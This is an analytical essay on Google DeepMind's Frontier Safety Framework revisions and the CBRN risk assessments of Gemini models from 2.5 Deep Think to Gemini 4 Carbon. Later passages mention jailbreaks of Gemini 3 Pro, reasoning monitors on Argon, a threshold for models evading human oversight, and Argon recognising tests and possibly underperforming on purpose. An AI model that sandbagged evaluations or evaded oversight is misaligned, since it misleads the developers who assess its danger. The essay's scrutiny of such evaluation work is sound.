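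In its announcement of version 2, Google DeepMind (2025) called security "a collective-action problem", since one company's measures lose much of their value to society if others don't adopt them. That is a good reason to press for common standards, not for each company to adjust to the weakest one. Stelling and colleagues likewise warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry over time.

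Version 3 limits the danger somewhat by requiring that the rival's model be public, have reached the same critical level, and have less effective safeguards than the Google model. Google DeepMind could therefore use this example to justify safeguards only slightly better than the worst on the market, but not safeguards weaker than everyone else's. The least careful developer thus has the most influence. If that developer publishes its model's weights, the effect is permanent, because nobody can recall them.

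In an October 2025 update, *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* said Google DeepMind and OpenAI now had their own equivalents of a footnote in Anthropic's policy. In that footnote, Anthropic had written that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The comparison is fair in substance, but Anthropic said that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. OpenAI promised to announce any such decision. Google DeepMind made none of these promises in version 3, so it could rely on a rival's weak safeguards in an unpublished safety case without anyone outside knowing.

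The same update adds that Google DeepMind went further by making part of its plan depend on what other laboratories do. That criticism fits version 2 better, because the company removed its warning about this from version 3 and kept only the milder point that the measures work properly if everyone applies them.

Version 3's security rules did, however, rely more on comparisons with rivals. Version 2 let Google DeepMind adjust the recommended security if comparable models had no demonstrable link to severe risks, which would be at least some evidence that the capability was less dangerous than people feared. Version 3 let the company do so if comparable public models had weaker security, even though that is no evidence that the capability is safe.

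### Security and the missing hold

Google DeepMind still recommended security level 2 for the CBRN level but changed its reasons. It now attributed the danger of a leak to the difficulty of building defences against some CBRN threats. It also had to justify a fairly low security level even though the attackers it considered were now more capable. It had previously argued simply that the attackers were unlikely to steal the model, but now claimed that those who stood to gain the most uplift were unlikely to be as serious a threat as RAND's OC3 groups.

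The new claim is more precise, but the actors who would gain the most are not necessarily those who would cause the most added harm. In the worked example, low-resourced actors have the larger relative gain, but medium-resourced groups account for nearly all the deaths. Medium-resourced groups are also better able to steal a model or pay someone else to steal one. A company that uses expected harm in its definition would need to consider that in its security recommendation too.

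The response-plan section of version 3 also omits the sentence in version 2 that allowed a response plan to include a hold on release or development. It keeps the neighbouring provision for additional tests when a model is still far from the level.

For a model that has reached the level, the loss is smaller than it looks, because the company still can't release the model without an approved safety case. Further development also requires adequate security, though the company can call its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. METR's December 2025 comparison, which used version 3, still lists Google DeepMind among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment and the eight with conditions for halting development.

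The deletion matters more for a model that has set off an alert but whose status is unclear, as with Deep Think in August. Under version 2, according to AGORA's copy of the text, one of the company's governance bodies had to review and approve the response plan for such a model, and the plan could include a hold. Version 3 requires approval of the safety case for a model that has reached a critical level but does not mention approval of response plans. If Google DeepMind's staff conclude that a model has set off the alert without reaching that level, they can release it without a safety case, and the framework no longer requires anyone to approve their response to the alert.

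## November 2025: Gemini 3 Pro falls below the alert threshold

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. Google DeepMind assessed the model under version 3 of the framework and concluded that it had not reached CBRN uplift level 1. The model did not reach the CBRN alert threshold either, although the older Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had in August. The company kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

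Outside tests support the claim that Gemini 3 Pro was more capable than earlier models. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that the model got the best scores yet on the center's text and vision tests, with double-digit gains on some tests over models only weeks older. Yet the company issued a weaker warning for this more capable model. That could be because the model offered attackers little help, or because the company had changed what it counted, and the published results partly support both explanations.

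### Results by method

The results come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company ran its full set of CBRN tests on a similar, earlier version of the model and made only limited checks on the final one.

On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3 Pro made statistically significant gains on LAB-Bench. It improved notably on Deep Think's score in the cloning section, which tests whether a model can plan how to assemble pieces of DNA. Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of failed virology experiments, showed no statistically significant change. That is mildly reassuring, since an amateur would need the most help with troubleshooting, but the leading models were already beating most specialists on these questions, so the lack of change does not mean the score is low.

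Specialists found the answers to the open-ended questions generally accurate but not very novel compared with what is on the web. The answers also consistently lacked the detail that low to medium resourced attackers would need to act on them. The questions now varied the attacker's "resource levels", which Google DeepMind had not listed among the variables in August. The company also reported results for all domains, so it seems to have added internal open-ended questions for chemistry, which it lacked when it tested Deep Think.

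The third method was red-teaming, in which experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage. For each stage, they had a short summary of what the internet alone would provide and tried to get something better from the model. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model helped mostly by saving time compiling public information. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable but contained little new information.

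"Little that was new" is a slightly odd standard for an amateur, who might not find information that is on the web, or recognise it as correct among wrong versions. Google DeepMind did not say who wrote the internet summaries. If an expert did, the summaries were probably better than what an untrained person would have found, and the comparison would understate how much the model helps that person.

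The company judged that time savings were not enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. It gave no figure for the time saved, though time is one of the resources a low-resourced attacker lacks. Suppose an attacker can work for a year, each attempt takes six months, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. Two attempts give a 19 per cent chance overall. If a model cuts each attempt to four months, the attacker can make three attempts in the same year and the chance rises to 27 per cent, even though each attempt is no more likely to work. This only happens if the model speeds up the slow steps. Saving a week of reading would barely shorten an attempt that includes a five-month wait for a delivery.

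### Useful to the trained, sometimes harmful to the untrained

Outside specialists tested the model on chemical and biological scenarios. They found that it might save time for technically trained users but had minimal "and sometimes negative" value for less trained users. They attributed this to answers that lacked detail and offered little beyond open sources.

A confident wrong answer can set a beginner back by weeks, and the testers of Deep Think had already noticed errors that only an expert would catch. Such errors could make a model less useful to beginners than to experts, even though beginners have more need of a patient tutor.

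This is the best evidence in the Gemini assessments that skill and resources should be considered separately. If the finding is right, Gemini 3 Pro would help a trained scientist with no money more than a rich group with no scientists. A threshold written for novices would miss most of that benefit, while version 3's wording should cover it. But the testers grouped users by training, not budget, so Google DeepMind learned about the effect of skill when the question was about resources. It did not report whether the trained users could have done the work with less money or fewer colleagues.

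A separate outside evaluation covered radiological and nuclear risks. It rated the model's potential for malicious use as "moderate", one level above minimal on a scale that also includes significant and catastrophic. The model's answers were not complete or actionable enough to give significant uplift. Google DeepMind considered both sets of outside results consistent with its own.

### A trial with 153 novices

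Google DeepMind also consulted preliminary results from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, evidence it had not had for earlier models. It said that Panoplia Laboratories organised the trial and that the Frontier Model Forum co-funded and coordinated it. It did not give the results.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It is the same trial, as their organisation, Active Site, was formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, according to METR (2026), whose researcher helped run the study. The funding also matches. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large laboratory study of novices that the Forum was paying for with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics.

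The trial had some ties to the companies whose models it tested. Google is a member of the Forum, and Google DeepMind staff, including Lewis Ho, one of the framework's developers, helped design and run the trial. But the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

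Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. The first, of 76 people, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Gemini 2.5 series, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, from late June to late August 2025, everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five harmless tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and no human guidance beyond training in safety and in using AI models.

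The main measure was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent), a difference far too small to be meaningful.

The results on the separate tasks look a little better for the models. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, and was statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern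 as a positive but not statistically significant trend.

Because there were so few successes, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI access makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The real effect could therefore be anything from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many.

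So the trial did not show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and a separate survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 per cent. The actual rate was much lower, so even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the result would have been statistically significant only about 36 per cent of the time. METR reports that the result surprised most of the specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Lowering them somewhat, but not to zero, seems about right.

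The uncertainty is a bigger problem for Google DeepMind under Version 3. In the invented example of expected harm, nearly all the added deaths came from groups whose chance of success the model had raised by only half. The trial's central estimate of uplift on a single task is almost that large. Google DeepMind wrote that the trial and its other tests "do not show evidence" of severe added harm. That is accurate, but the trial was too small to provide much evidence against such harm.

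### Why the models didn't help more

The participants' responses suggest some reasons. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because the hard part is seeing what a healthy culture looks like or how to hold a pipette. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI access came to see it as less useful, while people without access became more convinced that it would have helped them.

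The models were weakest at DNA assembly, often producing wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. The outside testers later found something similar with Gemini 3 Pro, which saved time but didn't make beginners competent.

Some of the shortfall may be due to how people used the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that practice would have fixed the problem. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, because later models, better tools and more experienced users could all change them.

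One of those changes may already have begun by November. Gemini 3 Pro's notable gain over Deep Think was on written questions about cloning, the part of the trial where the older models served participants poorly. Better written answers may not lead to better results for a novice, but the trial is still weakest as evidence about Gemini 3 Pro on cloning, because the new model had improved there. Participants could also switch freely between three companies' models, so the trial did not measure the effect of Gemini alone.

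The trial also complicates the argument from hands-on skill. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. The researchers had expected much worse results because people usually learn the task from a mentor. If novices can learn it from videos in a few weeks, a developer can't assume that every skill of this kind will hold attackers back.

### A test of skill in somebody else's laboratory

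The trial measured how people who lack skill perform, but almost nothing about people who lack resources. The researchers gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, allowed unlimited attempts and paid them by the hour. They deliberately left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and they caution that the results don't show whether participants could have set one up on their own.

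The participants were also not typical of the general public. Four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, though none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. They resemble the funded attacker in Anthropic's threshold, or the "non-expert" of version 1, far more than the "low-resourced actor" of version 2.

Under version 3, the trial's participants can represent one type of attacker, a group with moderate funds and no scientists. The trial doesn't cover scientists with little money, because the researchers excluded people with experience. It only partly covers novices with little money, because it removed the barrier of money before it started. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. A model might help such a novice find cheaper equipment, in which case the trial would underestimate the model's effect. Or the novice might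 never reach a laboratory, which would make the model's advice about growing cells useless.

METR similarly says that the trial directly covered only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work that was previously out of reach. It wants researchers to start piloting studies of expert teams now, but expects these to be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is hard to define. Neither the trial nor the proposed studies would test the effect of a tight budget.

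Time is a bigger obstacle than money to running more trials like this one. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year of concentrated work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR therefore suggests a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether companies are still interpreting their quick pre-release tests correctly. Google DeepMind said in November that it was also investing in laboratory trials.

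### The verdict on Deep Think

In August, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN critical capability level (CCL). In the November report, the company also wrote that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met."

Google DeepMind published little else on the subject. It did not describe the analysis, date it or say who carried it out. It also did not say whether it had used version 2's definition, under which it tested and released Deep Think, or version 3's, which replaced it seven weeks later. The next sentence, about Gemini 3 Pro, begins "Under the updated FSF", which may imply that the verdict on Deep Think came under the old rules, but the phrase is weak evidence for that.

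If the company used version 2, it found that Deep Think did not substantially increase a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties, even though its experts had seen substantial uplift in some stages of an attack. If it used version 3, it could have accepted that the model increased people's ability and still cleared it because the added harm would not be severe. An outsider can't tell which conclusion the company reached.

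Google DeepMind did explain the designation behind its August decision. When it judges whether a model may have reached a critical capability level (CCL), it applies a safety margin for uncertainty, including the limits of its tests and threat modelling. If the evidence doesn't exclude that the model has reached the level, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies the corresponding mitigations.

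The hypothetical laboratory has a 100-question test, an alert at 75 and an estimated danger mark of 90. Suppose its specialists think the true mark could be as low as 80. A model that scores 78 sets off the alert, but the specialists can still rule out that it has reached the level. A model that scores 84 is below their best estimate of the mark, but it falls under the new label because they can't rule out that it has reached the level. The label sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that the model is below the level.

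The alert threshold's weakness is that Google DeepMind sets the margin and doesn't publish it. "Mitigate accordingly" is also vague, because the company wrote a safety case for Deep Think but did not say that every model with this label must have one.

### Why the newer model set off no alert

Google DeepMind attributed the change at least partly to its new method. It wrote that it now assessed added harm in the real world more directly, "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation". It described the updated framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" and said that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold under that framework.

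Readers would need both models' results under both sets of rules to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method, but the company published only two of those four results.

| | August 2025 method (version 2) | November 2025 method (version 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert | Alert result not published |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not published | No alert |

The published scores don't explain why Gemini 3 Pro fell below the threshold, because they don't suggest it was less dangerous than Deep Think. It did better on LAB-Bench and about as well on virology. The expert evidence does suggest it was less dangerous, but the August panel estimated attackers' chances of success, while the November red teams compared the model's answers with prepared internet summaries. The company reported no estimate of attackers' chances for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two groups may have judged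 the models differently or just answered different questions.

The two models also aren't perfectly matched, because the standard Gemini 3 Pro lacks Deep Think's parallel reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think was the closer successor, but it was still in safety testing when CAIS wrote about the release.

In *Gemini 3*, Zvi Mowshowitz charged that the threshold had moved. He had asked Gemini 3 to read the report, and relayed its interpretation that cautious language was masking an awkward sequence in which an older model set off the alert, the company recalibrated, and the newer model no longer set it off. The model called the decision "scientifically defensible but structurally risky", and Mowshowitz broadly agreed. He worried that Google was relying on AI models' lack of practical know-how and had no good plan for noticing when they acquired it.

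A chatbot's reading of its own maker's report is not evidence of what the maker intended, but the events did happen in that order. Google DeepMind had already used the phrase "consistent and verified details" in August, in the Deep Think model card, to describe what its earlier models lacked, so it was already looking for such details when Deep Think set off the alert. Mowshowitz mistakenly treated this as a new, looser standard when he wrote that Google had decided things were basically fine unless a model could give such details.

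In its report, Google DeepMind defended the new method as following real-world harm more closely. This argument has some merit. An alert that goes off whenever a model knows a lot of chemistry would soon go off for every model, and staff would learn to ignore it. The company also published the new definition about two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro, so it didn't rewrite the definition after announcing the result. It changed the cybersecurity definition at the same time, and Gemini 3 Pro still set off that alert after solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, where the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six.

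But the cybersecurity alert was based on a score that anyone could compare with the previous one. The CBRN alert depended on expert judgement in both months, and the company published no criterion for deciding when the experts' findings would trigger it. The company also already knew the Deep Think result when it published the new definition.

Tying an early warning more closely to serious harm also risks making it late. In version 3, Google DeepMind said it might adjust an alert threshold if progress suggested that its safety buffer was "no longer adequate". An inadequate buffer is a reason to make the alert more sensitive, but the November change made it less sensitive, at least for this pair of models.

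The threshold moved in the sense that Google DeepMind changed what the alert measured, and the company disclosed the change. Nothing published shows that it did this to clear Gemini 3 Pro. It could have addressed most of the suspicion by reporting one model's results under both methods. This would have taken little extra work, since it had already run the August tests on Deep Think.

Google DeepMind soon relied on the same assessment for Gemini 3 Flash because Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. This is reasonable if the assessment was right, but any mistake in it would also affect the judgement about Flash.

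### Safeguards without an alert

Google DeepMind launched Gemini 3 Pro with safeguards against CBRN misuse, although it had found that the framework did not require them. It wrote that the safeguards "may include" filters on users' requests and further training to make the model's answers follow its safety rules. The model should refuse to give concrete help with an attack, but it may give answers that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook.

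That rule suits students and teachers, but it fits less well with the test results, in which attackers benefited mainly from having public information assembled quickly. A good summary of ten textbook chapters might save a trained person days of work, and the rule may not stop the model from writing one.

Red teams tested the safeguards, but the company did not publish how often the teams got past them. Mowshowitz complained about this and noted that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, had beaten the model's protections right away, as he does with every release. He also quoted Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, who reported that Gemini did worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on several safety measures, including help with bioweapons. Even so, Mowshowitz did not think Gemini 3 posed a frontier safety problem or that releasing it was a mistake.

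The company disclosed less about these protections in the Gemini 3 Pro report than it had for Deep Think. It did not mention the two-stage monitoring, the closing of abusive accounts or the reviewed safety case it had described in August. It listed ordinary security measures without a RAND level and wrote only that the launch had gone through "Google's internal decision making processes". It may have kept all the earlier protections without describing them again.

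There is a good argument for keeping safeguards on a model that doesn't strictly need them. METR points out that safeguards take months to build and that they improve with use, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will be late. But version 3 required no CBRN safety case for Gemini 3 Pro, so Google DeepMind could have weakened the safeguards later without having to show that the risk was still acceptable.

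## 2026: a lower tracked level, tighter security and newer models

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of the framework on 17 April 2026. The definition of CBRN uplift level 1 still refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and requires the model to add expected harm at a severe scale. The company added a lower threshold for CBRN attacks and raised the security it recommends for the critical level. It can also now revise an alert threshold after a model has triggered it. Unlike with earlier versions, the company issued no press release, according to a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, writing in frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

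At the end of July, Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1 as the latest. Its October report on Gemini 4 Argon used the tracked levels introduced in version 3.1.

### The same attackers, a smaller harm

The new threshold is the CBRN tracked capability level. A model reaches it if it gives low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios and this creates a "material risk" of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

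Both levels therefore cover the same attackers and differ in how much harm an attack would do. Anthropic and OpenAI instead assigned a more capable attacker to their higher tier. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, a model that greatly helped a state weapons programme, but nobody less capable, would reach neither level.

The lower level could still change which attackers count in practice. In the invented example of expected harm under version 3, low-resourced actors accounted for only 4 of the 104 added deaths, so a tester could easily overlook them. At the tracked level, the tester has to consider smaller attacks, which people with little money are more likely to manage. A poisoning that kills a handful of people might now count, although version 2 excluded it.

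The tracked level is also worded more clearly in one respect. It concerns the harm a single attack could do, while the critical level's wording leaves unclear whether each attack must be severe or the total added harm must be. The word "material" in the tracked level also excludes a one-in-a-billion increase in risk.

But Google DeepMind did not define "severe", "significant" or "resourced" in the new glossary. The entry for tracked levels only repeats the terms, describing "significant but not severe levels of harm". The GovAI author asked for future versions to explain what separates significant from severe harm.

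Suppose a model greatly increases the chance of an attack that would kill 300 people. If "severe" starts at 100 deaths, the model may be at the critical level, which would require the company to write a safety case. If it starts at 1,000, the model is probably at the tracked level and needs no safety case. Without a published figure, staff can decide how many deaths count as severe after they have seen what the model can do.

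### What each level requires

Both levels require a residual risk assessment, an estimate of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, before external release.

| | Critical level | Tracked level |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Severe | Significant but not severe |
| Early warning evaluations | Yes | Yes |
| Alert threshold below the level | Yes | No |
| Residual risk assessment, with approval, before external release | Yes | Yes |
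| Safety case | Yes | No |
| Security | Level 2+ recommended | No level recommended, but security must be adequate |

Version 3 treated a model as an acceptable risk if it had not reached any critical level. Version 3.1 also requires it to be below the tracked levels. This partly closes a gap in version 3, which let staff release a model that had set off an alert without anyone having to approve their response. A model close to the critical level has probably already reached the tracked one, and if so, a governance body must accept the remaining risk before release.

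The GovAI author called tracked levels good practice and suggested that other companies consider them, but found the governance section thin because it doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The strength of an approval rule depends on the people who apply it, and version 3.1 doesn't identify them.

The missing safety case may matter less than it seems, because the company can weigh the same factors for either level, much as in version 3. Setting them out in a safety case should make weak reasoning easier to spot, but version 3.1 doesn't require the company to publish the safety case.

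The tracked level describes harm that a model could already contribute to, so it differs from an alert, which is a forecast that a model may soon reach the critical level. A model could be at the tracked level without having set off any alert. In the hypothetical laboratory, for example, a model might score only 40 on the test for a severe attack, far below the alert threshold of 75, and still give good advice on a small chemical attack.

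### Moving the alert threshold

Version 3.1 says a response plan "may include updating the alert threshold" if the model's risks remain acceptable and its capabilities "remain distant" from the critical level. Version 3 suggested more testing for a model still far from that level.

The argument for the clause is that an alert threshold is an estimate that can be wrong. The hypothetical laboratory set its threshold at 75 because the danger mark was about 90 and models had gained up to 15 points between assessments. If the gains slow to 5 points, a model that scores 78 will set off the alert even though its successor will probably score about 83, still below the danger mark. The next couple of models would also set it off, and staff might start treating alerts as routine. If the laboratory raised the threshold to 85, an alert would again mean that the next model could reach the danger mark.

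The argument against raising the threshold is that slow progress may not last. If the laboratory raises it to 85 and gains then return to 15 points per model, one model could score 84 without triggering an alert and the next could score 99. Under the old threshold, the first of these models would have triggered an alert.

The timing is also awkward, because staff would be considering the change just after a model had set off the alert, when the company may want to release that model. The framework doesn't require anyone to approve the change or publish the old and new thresholds. Google DeepMind has never published the criterion for its CBRN alert, so outsiders couldn't tell if it had changed. The change log in version 3.1 lists the tracked levels and the new security level but doesn't mention this clause, unless "more detail on our risk management process" is meant to cover it.

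The two conditions provide some protection. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think would not have qualified in August 2025, because the company couldn't say that it was far from the critical level. In the glossary, alert thresholds also sit "marginally earlier" than critical levels, so a model that reaches one would rarely be far from the critical level unless the threshold was in the wrong place. Read this way, the clause lets the company correct mistakes, which is sensible. It would be easier to trust if the company had to publish each correction with its reasons.

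### Security level 2+

Google DeepMind now recommends "security level 2+" for models at the CBRN critical level. The "2+" is the company's own label for RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. Its examples of extra measures include:

- a dedicated team for insider risk
- background and identity checks on staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
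- red teams that imitate well-resourced hackers
- a search for intruders that runs around the clock

These are measures that the level "may include", so a developer could leave some out and still claim to meet it.

The objection to plain level 2 was that a stronger thief could steal the weights and pass them on to weaker attackers. Level 2+ answers much of this objection because it is meant to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The extra measures would make little sense if the company were worried only about theft by the people who would use the model in an attack. Yet the company still justifies the recommendation only by arguing that those people are unlikely to be as dangerous as RAND's OC3 groups, which include criminal hackers and insiders.

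Level 2+ is not designed to stop intelligence agencies, which could steal the weights and then share or lose them, and it may not stop a determined insider either. Google DeepMind recommends level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and describes it as level 2+ with additional measures to "prevent unilateral access" and stop people removing data. Level 2+ therefore doesn't seem to require a second person to be involved before someone can reach the weights. Background checks might keep out people who are obvious risks, and a team watching for insider threats might catch a theft in progress, but one trusted employee acting alone could still succeed.

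The change may also have required less of Google than it appears to. The company wrote in version 3.1 that its "baseline controls", such as background checks and access restrictions, already dealt with employees who might misuse its models. Background checks are also on the list of extra measures for level 2+, so Google was probably already taking at least some of those measures.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Flash models

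Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, two months before version 3.1 of the framework, and the matching numbers are a coincidence. According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the company ran a full evaluation, mostly in Deep Think mode, and found that the model was below the CBRN alert threshold and had not reached CBRN uplift level 1.

The company's description of the model's answers had become more worrying, though. In November, it had said that Gemini 3 Pro's answers lacked the detail attackers would need to act on them. It now said that Gemini 3.1 Pro could give "highly accurate and actionable information". It cleared the model because the instructions for critical stages were still not novel, complete or detailed enough to significantly help low to medium resourced actors. The model's safety thus depended on its weakness at the hardest stages, much as Gemini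 2.5 Pro's had a year earlier.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result makes it more likely that the new assessment method explains why Gemini 3 Pro didn't set off an alert when the older Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had. The standard Gemini 3 Pro's lack of Deep Think's parallel reasoning could also have explained the difference, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Deep Think mode, outperformed Gemini 3 Pro on a range of general benchmarks, and still didn't set off an alert. This doesn't rule out a real difference in how much the models helped.

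The company published scores for some of the other risks. On a test of machine learning research, for instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 against Gemini 3 Pro's 1.04. For CBRN, the card contained no scores and only two sentences explaining the verdict. The company referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more on its evaluations.

In the same card, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model stays below an alert threshold, "we can assume" that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the critical level. This was a return to firmer wording, which it had softened to "unlikely" in June 2025. The return was hard to justify because Deep Think had set off an alert less than two months after that change.

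The CBRN finding did not restrict the release. Google offered Gemini 3.1 Pro through its app and several developer services, and kept its CBRN safeguards in place. Google did not assess the model against the tracked level because that level did not yet exist. That level would probably have been harder to rule out than the critical level, since actionable advice that fails at the most difficult stages might still be enough for a smaller attack with fewer such stages.

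The Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (March 2026) also predates the tracked level. Version 3.1 of the framework allows a lighter review before release for later models of this kind. If a model isn't at the frontier, staff may use its size, origins and general benchmark results to decide whether it needs a full assessment. This saves effort on models that are clearly weaker than one the company has already tested. It works less well if a small model is unusually good at biology, because general benchmarks might not show it.

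By autumn, the line included Gemini 3.8 Flash. In October, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was a significant step up from previous Gemini models in the areas the framework covers. This implies that the Flash models were less capable than Argon in those areas, but it doesn't establish whether any of them had reached the tracked level.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced Argon on 30 September. His *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. At first, Google gave access only to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). About two weeks later, it opened the model to developers, businesses and paying subscribers (Hindustan Times, *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*).

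The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* attributes the restriction to the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities and quotes Google as saying that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* gives the same reason and quotes Kavukcuoglu as writing that "frontier capabilities at this level" required a phased approach. Neither account ties the restriction to CBRN risk, although Google DeepMind had a significant CBRN finding to report.

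That finding appeared in a 217-page safety report in October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the report's summary, in which the company wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds ("unmitigated" means without safeguards). One was CBRN uplift level 1 "for biological information risks", which the company took to indicate "a potential of informational uplift with severe harm potential".

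The word "approaching" makes Argon's status unclear. With Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the level. If it chose its words for Argon as carefully, it meant only that Argon might be close to the level, which is roughly what an alert is supposed to indicate. But "severe harm potential" sounds more like the level itself, and Mowshowitz took the summary to mean that Argon had potentially crossed key thresholds. The difference matters because version 3.1 requires a safety case only for a model that has reached the critical level.

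The finding concerns only biology, so it doesn't put Argon near the critical level for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is also limited to information, which made no clear difference to novices on the core tasks of the 2025 laboratory trial but might do more for a trained scientist with little money. The summary does not say which of these people Argon would help.

Google DeepMind assessed the CBRN tracked level separately in the report. The summary's list of thresholds that the company could not rule out includes a tracked level for models that might evade human oversight, but not the CBRN one. Under the definitions, a model that might contribute to severe harm doesn't necessarily contribute to the lesser harm that the tracked level covers. For example, it might be useful mainly for working with a contagious agent, where a successful attack would be severe, and add little to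 simpler attacks.

Google made Argon generally available despite its CBRN result, so it was again relying on safeguards. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model blocks more CBRN requests than earlier models did and that three layers of protection work during a conversation. Google first analyses the request and its context. Components inside the model then check for dangerous requests that appear harmless, and a monitor follows the model's reasoning and can end the conversation.

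This improves on the monitoring that the company described for Deep Think, which reviewed conversations after they had happened. Protection during the conversation might stop a dangerous answer before the attacker sees it. But blocking more requests doesn't show that the safeguards resist a skilled attacker, and a model can block more requests by refusing more students. Google DeepMind tested resistance to jailbreaks separately for chemical and biological harm, which is the more relevant measure.

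Mowshowitz reports that Argon is much better than earlier models at recognising when it is being tested, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. A model that recognises a test of its weapons knowledge might give worse answers than it could, and its developer would then underestimate the danger. Google DeepMind included a section in the CBRN chapter on this possibility and on deliberate underperformance.

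Mowshowitz was not alarmed by Argon overall, but he found the report frustrating because it often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant. He noted that companies increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. In his view, this works in a company with a strong safety culture but "utterly fails" in one that is only putting on a show of safety. He thought the three major laboratories' decisions had seemed reasonable so far, but that none of them was willing to commit to anything.

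### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) emphasised the model's cybersecurity skills and its ability to work on long tasks. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Google again released the model first to a limited group of cyber defenders, and it built Carbon's safeguards on Argon's. That article gives detailed security test results but no CBRN finding. On 10 November, Google made the model available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

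Argon's result doesn't settle Carbon's status. Google trained Carbon for software and security work, so it may be no better than Argon at biology. But Google also called Carbon its strongest model, so it may have improved enough to need a new assessment. The case for releasing Argon already had to allow for the possibility that it might be approaching the critical level for CBRN, so even a modest gain in biology could matter.
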